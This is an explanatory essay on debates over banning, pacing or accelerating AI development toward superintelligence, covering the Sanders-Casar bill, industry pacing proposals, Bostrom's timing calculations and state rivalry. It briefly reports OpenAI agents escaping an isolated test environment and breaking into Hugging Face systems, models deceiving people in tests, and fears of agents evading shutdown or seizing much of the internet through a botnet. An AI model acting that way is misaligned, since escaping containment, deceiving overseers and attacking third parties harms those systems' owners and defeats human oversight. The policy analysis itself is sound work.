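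The Sanders bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence and immediately pause work on advanced AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill's official section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that, so the pause would cover work on practically every frontier model. The threshold is ten times as high as the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

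A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of scientific advisers, would write the rules that end the pause. After that, Stan reported, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before starting development and get approval before releasing anything to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would watch for dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command, and supervise their removal. If somebody built a superintelligence anyway, the department would supervise its destruction.

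People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compared this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explained as forced dissolution and loss of their charters.

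Sanders argued that the companies were already losing control of their products. His office cited a case from that summer in which OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Some people inside the industry agree with him. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quoted endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said the current path would most likely end in catastrophe for humanity.

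In early October 2026 the bill had little chance of passing. Republicans controlled Congress, and President Trump had told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence and not rein it in. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that the sponsors wanted Democrats to make the bill a top priority if the party won both houses in the November elections. Even then, the bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

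### Would the definition catch existing systems?

The sponsors changed their definition within three weeks. In the summary accompanying the announcement, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording included machines only as capable as a person, so the sponsors may have been close to banning a product on sale. OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day of the announcement, and Axios reported that the company's president thought it might qualify as AGI.

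By 23 September the definition covered systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The new wording is narrower than the old but still much broader than Bostrom's definition, which compares the machine with the best human brains. The sponsors' wording doesn't specify whether the machine has to beat an average person or an expert, or what counts as a domain. If the comparison is with an average person, some current models may be close to qualifying.

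Roll Call also reported a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to deceive people, to change their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Existing models have repeatedly deceived people in tests, so a strict reading of this clause might cover more of today's systems than the definition of superintelligence does.

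Supporters can reply that a law that catches a few harmless systems does less damage than a law that misses a lethal one. They can also say that the department could settle the details, as regulators do in other industries. The first reply works well for a pause on new projects but less well for long prison sentences, because engineers need to know beforehand whether they are committing a crime, and nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. Congress could largely solve this by protecting developers who follow an approved plan and stop when a forbidden ability appears. A compute threshold avoids the problem, but compute is only a rough measure of ability.

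### Would other countries stop?

Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. In Grace's game, their fear is that the United States holds back while another country builds. Trump sees AI as this kind of contest, and said in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

The sponsors want the new department and the State Department to seek agreements banning superintelligence everywhere, with export controls to limit what other countries can build in the meantime. But the American pause would start before those agreements were reached. If foreign developers are years behind, the United States could pause without losing its lead, and its offer to other governments would be more believable because it had already stopped. If they are only months behind, a year's pause might let them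 take the lead. The United States would also have less to offer other governments in return for a promise to stop.

Grace argued that if the United States would slow down if not for China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down, and that people who fear a race could be talking to Chinese officials and scientists as well as American ones. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, also wants an enforceable deal between the two countries. He praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred a more measured approach than their ban.

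A promise to stop only if others stop, like the one the San Francisco protesters asked for, does not give a rival the lead, but it achieves nothing until the last important developer agrees. A treaty faces the same difficulty with states that refuse to join. For that reason, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A believable threat might deter a small state, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start the kind of war that the campaign's supporters also want to avoid.

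### How would a ban end?

Under the bill, the pause ends when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly appointing people willing to write weak rules. The ban on superintelligence has no such condition, so only a new act of Congress could lift it.

The longer a ban lasts, the more it delays AI's benefits. ITIF (2026), a think tank that studies technology policy, called the bill a profound mistake because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower prices for families. Casar answered that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he too hoped for medical breakthroughs. Grace had argued earlier that narrower AI could do much for medicine and longevity without a general superintelligence. Both arguments would satisfy someone who wants better medicines soon,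 but not someone who thinks only a superintelligence could cure ageing within their lifetime.

MIRI does not want a ban to last forever either, and has written that never building superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy. It expects regulators to have difficulty telling when it is safe to start again. The Statement on Superintelligence has the same problem, since scientists may be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe while the law forbids anyone to build it. They could study weaker systems, but those may behave well only because they are weak.

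Nate Soares, MIRI's president, proposed a way round this. During the ban, people would try to improve human intelligence or copy human minds into computers, and the resulting smarter people would work out how to align AI. He thought officials could judge success in this work more easily than in alignment. Others who favour a moratorium replied that copying a mind is probably decades away, and that even a kind person with superhuman powers might destroy everyone by accident. If they are right, the ban would have to last much longer than most campaigners suggest, or end before the question of safety was settled.

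Some critics fear that AI research would never restart once governments had stopped it. Grace found this hard to take seriously and expected any delay to end eventually by default. Lifting a ban would make companies a great deal of money, and they would lobby for it every year, so campaigners probably have more reason to worry that a ban would end too early.

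## The case for pacing AI from within companies and governments

People who want to pace AI from within agree with campaigners that safety work is falling behind, but they want companies to keep building more capable systems, slowly enough to make each one safe before starting the next. They think people who work at AI companies or advise governments can do more to bring this about than a mass campaign can.

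### Changing the order of arrival

The position rests on differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible and lucrative technology, but that people could still affect which technologies came first. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

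Suppose someone will be able to make a certain engineered virus in ten years, but a vaccine against it will take twelve, leaving people defenceless for two years. If extra funding brings the vaccine forward by eighteen months, and limits on publishing delay the virus by a year, the vaccine arrives six months before the virus. This takes both changes, but it doesn't require banning a whole field of biology.

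In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the order in which superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology might arrive. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, whereas a superintelligence that comes first and goes well could protect them from nanotechnology. If, for illustration, nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk and superintelligence a 20 per cent risk, the first order gives a total risk of 28 per cent and the second about 20 per cent. This seems to favour hurrying AI, but Bostrom also thought that superintelligence would be less dangerous if people had longer to work out how to control it. By this reasoning, slowing AI is worthwhile only if the extra preparation reduces risk by more than an earlier superintelligence would.

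The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends III*, used similar reasoning to defend his own career. He thought slower progress toward AGI was usually better, yet he had helped with projects that aimed to create it. He argued that the important thing was how fast AGI progressed relative to work on controlling it. Joining the field sped up AGI a little, but it also meant he could raise the very low share of AI researchers who cared about control. He admitted that he might be deluding himself. Many safety-minded employees of AI companies now make the same trade-off, which is worthwhile only if their influence on colleagues outweighs what they add to capabilities.

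### The AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wanted to build AGI, considered in 2012 whether a machine could slow AI development. His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. Its makers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It would help end disease and scarcity, prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened its work, and hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. In the meantime, people could study the singularity and decide what they wanted from it.

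A machine like this would solve the enforcement problem that treaties face. But its makers would have to get a superhuman AI to keep its goals and respect people's wishes while it had enormous power, which is a large part of the problem the delay was meant to give them time to solve. The proposal makes sense only if a limited superhuman AI is much easier to make safe than an unlimited one, and if people would accept being watched by it for up to two centuries.

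### Governance as expert work

In a 2017 talk in Boston, Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, reported a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, possibly with human extinction. He wanted people to work on reducing that risk and saw two broad ways to do it. Computer scientists could work on safety, and others could work on what he called AI strategy, which covers relations between states, competition between developers and the rules for whoever controls the technology.

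He connected the two by conjecturing that alignment might not be very hard if developers have enough time to test a finished system, much as companies test drugs, but almost impossible if they don't. If so, safety depends heavily on whether competition leaves developers time and incentive to run the tests. Experts could help by modelling technology races, measuring what different countries can build, and designing safety standards.

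Dafoe's list of useful work included media strategy and public outreach, but he was asking for skilled staff, not a protest movement. He had receptive listeners in Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who were already asking what voting rule people should use to control a superintelligence. That was encouraging, but they had little to lose by asking about governance in 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit with no products to sell. The conjecture may also be too hopeful, because an unsafe system that behaves well while it is weak could pass its tests.

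### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter had 1,134 signatures at first, and the programmer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324. Fortune (2026) listed Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers.

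The signers wanted to be able to slow down in case they needed to. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" for security measures and stronger oversight, in a sentence quoted by Reece (2026), a software developer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that governments and companies had to lay this groundwork in advance, because otherwise they would be unable to coordinate when necessary or would have to use much worse methods. The reasoning behind MIRI's "off switch" is the same, although MIRI wants to stop AI and most of the signers work on building it.

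A request for tools is easy to sign because it doesn't oblige anyone to use them. OpenAI endorsed the letter but said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Each company fears that if it slows down alone, the others will overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this problem to the prisoner's dilemma, and Grace's game has the same structure when building carries no risk of destruction. Government tools could help, for instance by letting each company check that its rivals had slowed down too.

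### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to advance much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

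He proposed three steps.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, from groups such as the testing organisation METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help because some of these agreements raise legal problems.
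3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The order makes sense because a company has little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down if nobody can see inside the rival's laboratories. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei did not make the third step a condition for starting the other two, and he wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips in the meantime.

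Amodei thought that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considered today's models very valuable for alignment research and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He believed that a delay in 2023 would have pushed back the safety date almost as far as the build date, but that a delay now would not.

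Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that Amodei was right. However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse, but it might not delay superintelligence, because a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

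Governments were less welcoming. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, portrayed the essay as an attempt to hold back China. This is a serious problem for the plan, because its second step needs Washington's help and its third needs Beijing's. The two governments did, however, agree that month to hold talks on AI.

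### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The accord covers frontier models of the kind companies already sell, so its name is misleading for anyone used to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

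The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four layers of control that the signatories agreed to. A company monitors its models during training and use, partly to make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

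Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* noted that it is not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the signatories also did not choose a common auditor or testing method. They left open whether to turn the four layers into law later.

The accord resembles Amodei's first step but has no equivalent of the limits on progress in his second. A company could satisfy every auditor and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." For advocates of pacing, the accord was useful mainly because better inspection would make a later agreement on speed easier to verify.

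### Why work from inside?

People inside a company have better access than campaigners. They know about a training run before the public does and can object while it is still easy to change. Companies also have regular access to officials. In testimony for Anthropic to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Chhabra (2025) urged the United States to protect its lead in AI, calling advanced chips and the tools to make them the most important controllable factor in whether China catches up. So a company can present its views on AI policy to officials, but it may use that access to ask for restrictions on its competitors rather than on itself.

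Insiders may also be more credible. A chief scientist who wants the power to slow AI is speaking against an obvious commercial interest, and is harder to dismiss as ignorant of the technology. However, a warning that a company's products are dangerously powerful also advertises their power. Some readers took Amodei's September essay as marketing for Anthropic's coming share offering. An expensive action would be better evidence of sincerity than an essay. In late November, Anthropic held back the general release of new advanced models and delayed its next round of training by six weeks, which Amodei said was costly. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news, so it is hard to say how much its owners gave up.

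A third advantage is that a developer can slow one dangerous activity and leave the rest alone, while a law based on training compute treats all large training runs alike. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* described a new rule under which Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained AI to research future models. This adds only about an eighth to the time if each generation takes four months, but it would double the time if AI systems cut the cycle to two weeks. A fixed wait therefore matters most when recursive self-improvement is fastest, which is when Amodei thinks people most need to slow down.

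The last part of the argument is that careful developers should stay in front. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival can spend up to six months on extra safety work before it loses the lead. Anthropic similarly argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules. Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also describes a "Race to the Top", in which competitors have to copy one company's good practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those employers nearly always become more interested in the practice.

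Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Suppose a careful company brings the arrival of superintelligence forward by a year because its rivals try to keep up, and later uses its six-month lead for safety work. The world has six months less than if the company had never existed, unless its research or example made up the difference. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thought this was a poor trade, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can still influence others from second place. Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without the company.

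### Can companies restrain themselves?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the plan depends on the firms it is supposed to restrain. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic might earn a fifth of what the employees at the next desk earn, and would eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators were paid as much as employees, the money would probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf thought the evaluators would probably end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

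Early experience partly supports him. Mowshowitz wrote in December that companies had let evaluators in, which he welcomed, but had withheld some of the access they had promised, to protect their intellectual property. Outsiders can still find things that a company would miss or keep to itself, but they can't be sure they have seen the worst if the company decides what they see.

Karpf also accused Amodei, not quite fairly, of believing that the public should trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei's September essay called on governments to make other frontier companies match Anthropic's commitment, and in November he outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement and a broader provision for pacing. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws. Part of the objection still holds, because a company that helps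 write the rules may choose ones that suit it. Mowshowitz liked much of the outline but worried that companies could comply with it only on paper. He noted that Anthropic already had one safety framework for a California law and a separate policy that it treated as the real one.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Voluntary promises are also easy to take back. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. In February 2026 the company dropped that commitment and said it would hold back on its own only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

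Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the world could become less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would find it harder to do useful safety research. Anthropic also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, that politicians had turned against regulation, and that no company could put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone.

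These arguments are reasonable, and the first is the same one that keeps both players building in a race. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The new condition would also do little if every company adopted it, because only a company with a large lead would ever have to slow down, and no company would have to once the others had caught up. That is a good reason to want a law or a binding agreement, but it doesn't justify relying on company policies until there is one.

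Anthropic has since partly reversed course. In a roadmap dated 19 October 2026, it planned a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company can change this goal too, though its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) publicly archives goals it has completed or substantially altered, which makes a withdrawal easier to notice.

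Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He does say Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz saw no explanation of how the company would find this out in time. Mowshowitz also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If Amodei would, he and the campaigners disagree mostly about what governments can achieve; if not, they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much its benefits are worth.

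## The case for speeding up or leaving the pace alone

Opponents of a slowdown give four main reasons, and few hold all four. Some want superintelligence soon because it might save people who are dying now. The American government does not want to fall behind China. Some investors and engineers believe that new technology nearly always does more good than harm. Others think the pace of AI is beyond anyone's control, so trying to change it would be a waste of effort.

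### The cost of delay to people now alive

Bostrom has written about the ethics of delay since "Astronomical Waste" (2003), and his answer depends on whose lives he counts. That paper counts everyone who might ever live. It estimates that the surrounding galaxies, if settled, could support so many people that each second of delay loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives. Despite that loss, Bostrom concluded that anyone who counts future people equally should put safety far ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for one billion years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of the total, while extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of ten million years.

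He added that the answer might differ on a person-affecting view, which gives weight to people who exist or will exist anyway, but does not treat it as a loss if other possible people never exist. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the same contrast. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, the person-affecting view favours speed because people alive today are likely to die within a century and advanced technology might save them.

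Some invented figures show how strong this reason is. Suppose a sixth of the people now alive would die during a 20-year delay, and that a successful superintelligence would save everyone still living. If launching it today carries a 50 per cent risk of killing everybody, the delay saves more of them only if it brings the risk below 40 per cent. If the risk today is 10 per cent, the delay saves fewer of them even if it removes the risk completely, because five-sixths is less than 90 per cent.

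Bostrom (2026) works out the person-affecting case in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People now alive can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a chance *x* that it kills everyone, raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97 per cent. If superintelligence raised the 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

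This compares launching now with never launching. If people can wait while research makes the launch safer, Bostrom's formula for the best wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, the best wait is zero. The idea is to keep waiting as long as a further year of research saves more life than people lose by dying in the meantime.

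The table below shows one of his cases, in which the risk starts at 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first two rows use his formula, and the last two apply the 2003 reasoning to the same case.

| Whose lives count | Further assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | Remaining life expectancy rises to 1,400 years | 8 months | 19 per cent |
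| People now alive | Remaining life expectancy rises to 60 years | 11 years | 6 per cent |
| All future generations | Other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year | 29 years | 0.9 per cent |
| All future generations | No other danger, and a billion years at stake | 160 years | About 1 in 100 million |

So Bostrom's answer reverses if future generations count. Even people who count them may not want to wait for ever, because something else could destroy humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks than that, which is worrying if a few of them run the leading projects.

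Bostrom overstates how many people would die during a short wait. He assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year to get an average of 40 remaining years of life. But he also reports that 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. Most people now alive will die decades from now. With the actual death rate in his formula, the best wait in the first row rises from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less if the rate increases as those people age.

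An 85-year-old may not live another 11 years. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor generally gain more from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, so a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should wait less. This is probably the most sympathetic argument for speed. But everyone shares the risk, so a healthy child who could easily have waited would also die if the launch went wrong.

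Many people also care whether humanity continues after they die, which a sum of their own life-years leaves out. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic complained that the calculation assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote it as vague support for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he would defend the person-affecting view only as one part of a more plausible view, not as correct all things considered.

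How much people lose from a delay also depends on what medicine can do without superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most of them would still be alive to benefit. Anyone who wants both a long delay and cures for people now alive therefore has a strong reason to fund research on ageing.

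Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, read Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush, and called accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's advice is more mixed. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI sooner and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a pause could backfire, for example by pushing the work into military programmes, building up an overhang or hardening into a permanent ban. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

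### Rivalry between states

The American government's case for speed is mostly about China. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", recommended removing rules that hinder AI, speeding up permits for data centres and helping American companies sell AI to allies. It also recommended research on understanding and controlling AI systems, so the policy leaves some room for safety work that doesn't slow development.

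Trump restated the policy to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything to "control or stifle" AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people had to manage very carefully. He has often warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, as Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) noted.

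Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* also quotes Trump telling the forum that Americans had "just invented" superintelligence. As in the White House accord, he evidently meant the AI that companies already sell. Good experience with those products is a reason to sell more of them, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could control a machine far more capable than people.

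Leading the Future, a political spending group that launched in August 2025, makes a similar case to American voters and candidates. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that its money came from OpenAI's president and investors in the company. The group wants a single national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. It argues that separate laws would slow American companies, eliminate jobs and help China take the lead. The complaint about separate laws is reasonable, since a small company may struggle to follow fifty sets of rules. But Congress could replace them with one strict law, so to make the case for a fast pace, the group also has to argue that the national framework should be light.

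The rivalry argument is strongest when a rival would keep building regardless. In Grace's game, a player who is sure the other will build should usually build too. But that game has only two choices, and governments can also choose how fast to go. Suppose that racing raises a country's chance of finishing first from 60 to 80 per cent, but also raises the risk that whoever wins loses control of the AI from 10 to 20 per cent. If a safe victory for the country scores 100, a disaster 0 and a rival's safe victory *v*, then holding back has an expected score of 54 + 0.36*v* and racing has one of 64 + 0.16*v*. Racing is better only if *v* is below 50, meaning the country considers a rival's safe victory less than half as good as its own.

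The numbers are invented, but they show what a supporter of racing has to believe. Many Americans would put *v* for China below 50, perhaps far below, if they expect the winner to dominate everyone permanently. Others may think that a Chinese superintelligence that kept people alive and reasonably well off would be much better than an American one that killed them. Either way, racing looks worse the more danger it adds. A government can also protect its lead without speeding up its own companies, by restricting a rival's access to chips.

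The argument also assumes China would refuse a deal. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A year earlier he had promoted a world body to set AI rules, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Xi may have wanted to restrain the country in the lead, and neither proposal committed China to building more slowly. In September, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). If he was right about China, a deal is unlikely for now. But American officials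 could learn more about China's intentions by proposing limits with inspections than by assuming it would refuse.

### Optimism about technology

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He argued that technology is the only lasting source of economic growth, and that growth lifts people out of poverty and illness. Free markets, he argued, reward people for finding better technology, which makes the next improvement easier to find and pay for. He wrote that any slowdown in AI would cost lives, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them, had it not been held back, is a form of murder. The ideas he opposed included existential risk and the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence it is safe.

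He named some of the effective accelerationists among his inspirations. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as Beff Jezos, co-founded this online movement, also called "e/acc", in 2022. Its founders argued from thermodynamics that life and civilisation tend to grow by capturing more energy, and that people should help this process instead of trying to control it centrally. They felt no special loyalty to biological life, so some of them might regard a future without humans as a success. The argument has a large gap for anyone who wants humans to survive, because a physical tendency can exist without being good for people.

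Andreessen's version is harder to dismiss. People have predicted disaster from many technologies that turned out well, and too much caution also harms people. When public fear slowed the building of nuclear power stations, for instance, utilities burned more coal, and the smoke killed people. Regulators tend to get the blame for accidents they allow but not for cures they delay, so they have a reason to be too cautious.

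The best reply is that people made most earlier technologies safe by trial and error. Engineers studied aeroplane crashes and built better aeroplanes, and each crash left plenty of people alive to learn from it. The makers of a superintelligence may have to succeed at the first attempt, as Yudkowsky argued in 2008, so success with those earlier technologies is poor evidence about this one. The historical record also can't include a technology that caused human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it.

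Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 as a fellow optimist. He agreed that delaying most technologies does great harm, but thought AI was different because it might become a new kind of mind that outcompetes people. He proposed "d/acc", in which the *d* stands for defence, among other things. It resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, and the technologies it would speed up include vaccines and secure software. Someone can accept d/acc and still welcome nearly every invention other than AI.

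Andreessen's claim that delay leads to deaths is Bostrom's calculation with the risk set to zero, and with no risk the formula always gives immediate launch as the best choice. Andreessen and the people he criticises could therefore agree that delay leads to deaths and still disagree about whether AI might kill many more people. A general history of technology can't settle that disagreement.

### Can anyone govern the pace?

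The last argument is that somebody will build superintelligence whatever governments do. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, in *Superintelligence*, seems to support this. It holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. If the conjecture is right and superintelligence is possible, somebody will eventually build it as long as research continues.

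The conjecture doesn't include a date. It would be true whether superintelligence was first built in 2030 or in 2130, so it doesn't support the claim that the date is fixed. It also begins with a condition, which leaves open the possibility that people stop the work.

Bostrom noticed that people apply the futility argument selectively. When a government proposes to cut funding for a field, researchers may object that foreigners will make the same discoveries anyway. They almost never say this when a government proposes to increase funding, although the extra money would be wasted if the work would happen regardless. In debates about AI, people who fear that regulation would stifle it or who ask for faster permits believe that governments can change its pace. The futility argument therefore conflicts with the rivalry argument, though politicians and lobbyists often use both.

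A more careful version of the argument is that governments could change the date, but not by enough to matter. Bostrom suspects that the time until AGI is hard to affect because it depends largely on how difficult the problem is and on investment by intense competitors. He thinks companies and officials may have more control over how long they wait before deploying it. Judging whether a delay would be too short to matter requires evidence about how far behind the remaining developers are. Suppose a rule stops the leading companies, and the most capable group outside it has a hundredth of their computing power. If the amount needed for a given result falls to a third each year, that group will match today's leaders in a little over four years. The rule would only have caused a delay, but four years is longer than many of the waits Bostrom recommends.

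Someone who is certain that the date superintelligence will be built is fixed has no reason to want AI to go faster, because they believe nothing can speed it up. For the same reason, they can't object that a pause would delay cures. They could still object that a pause would be expensive or would change who builds superintelligence first, and they would have a strong reason to put all their effort into alignment research.

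## What earlier movements for and against technologies achieved

Six past campaigns for or against new technologies offer some evidence on whether politics can change when a technology arrives. Three tried to speed up a technology (space colonies, molecular nanotechnology and cryonics), and three tried to stop or slow one (supersonic airliners, certain genetic experiments and genetically modified crops). In each case it is hard to know what would have happened without the campaign. The best evidence usually comes from another country where campaigners lost or never tried.

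### Space colonies and the Moon Treaty

In the 1970s Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, proposed that people should live in large enclosed habitats in space instead of on the surface of other planets. *California Dreamin'* (McCray, 2012) puts his cost estimate for the first one at about $30 billion, compared with about $25 billion for the Apollo programme. McCray, a historian, uses the term "visioneers" for people like O'Neill, who backed a grand vision of the future with detailed engineering studies and then sought money and public support.

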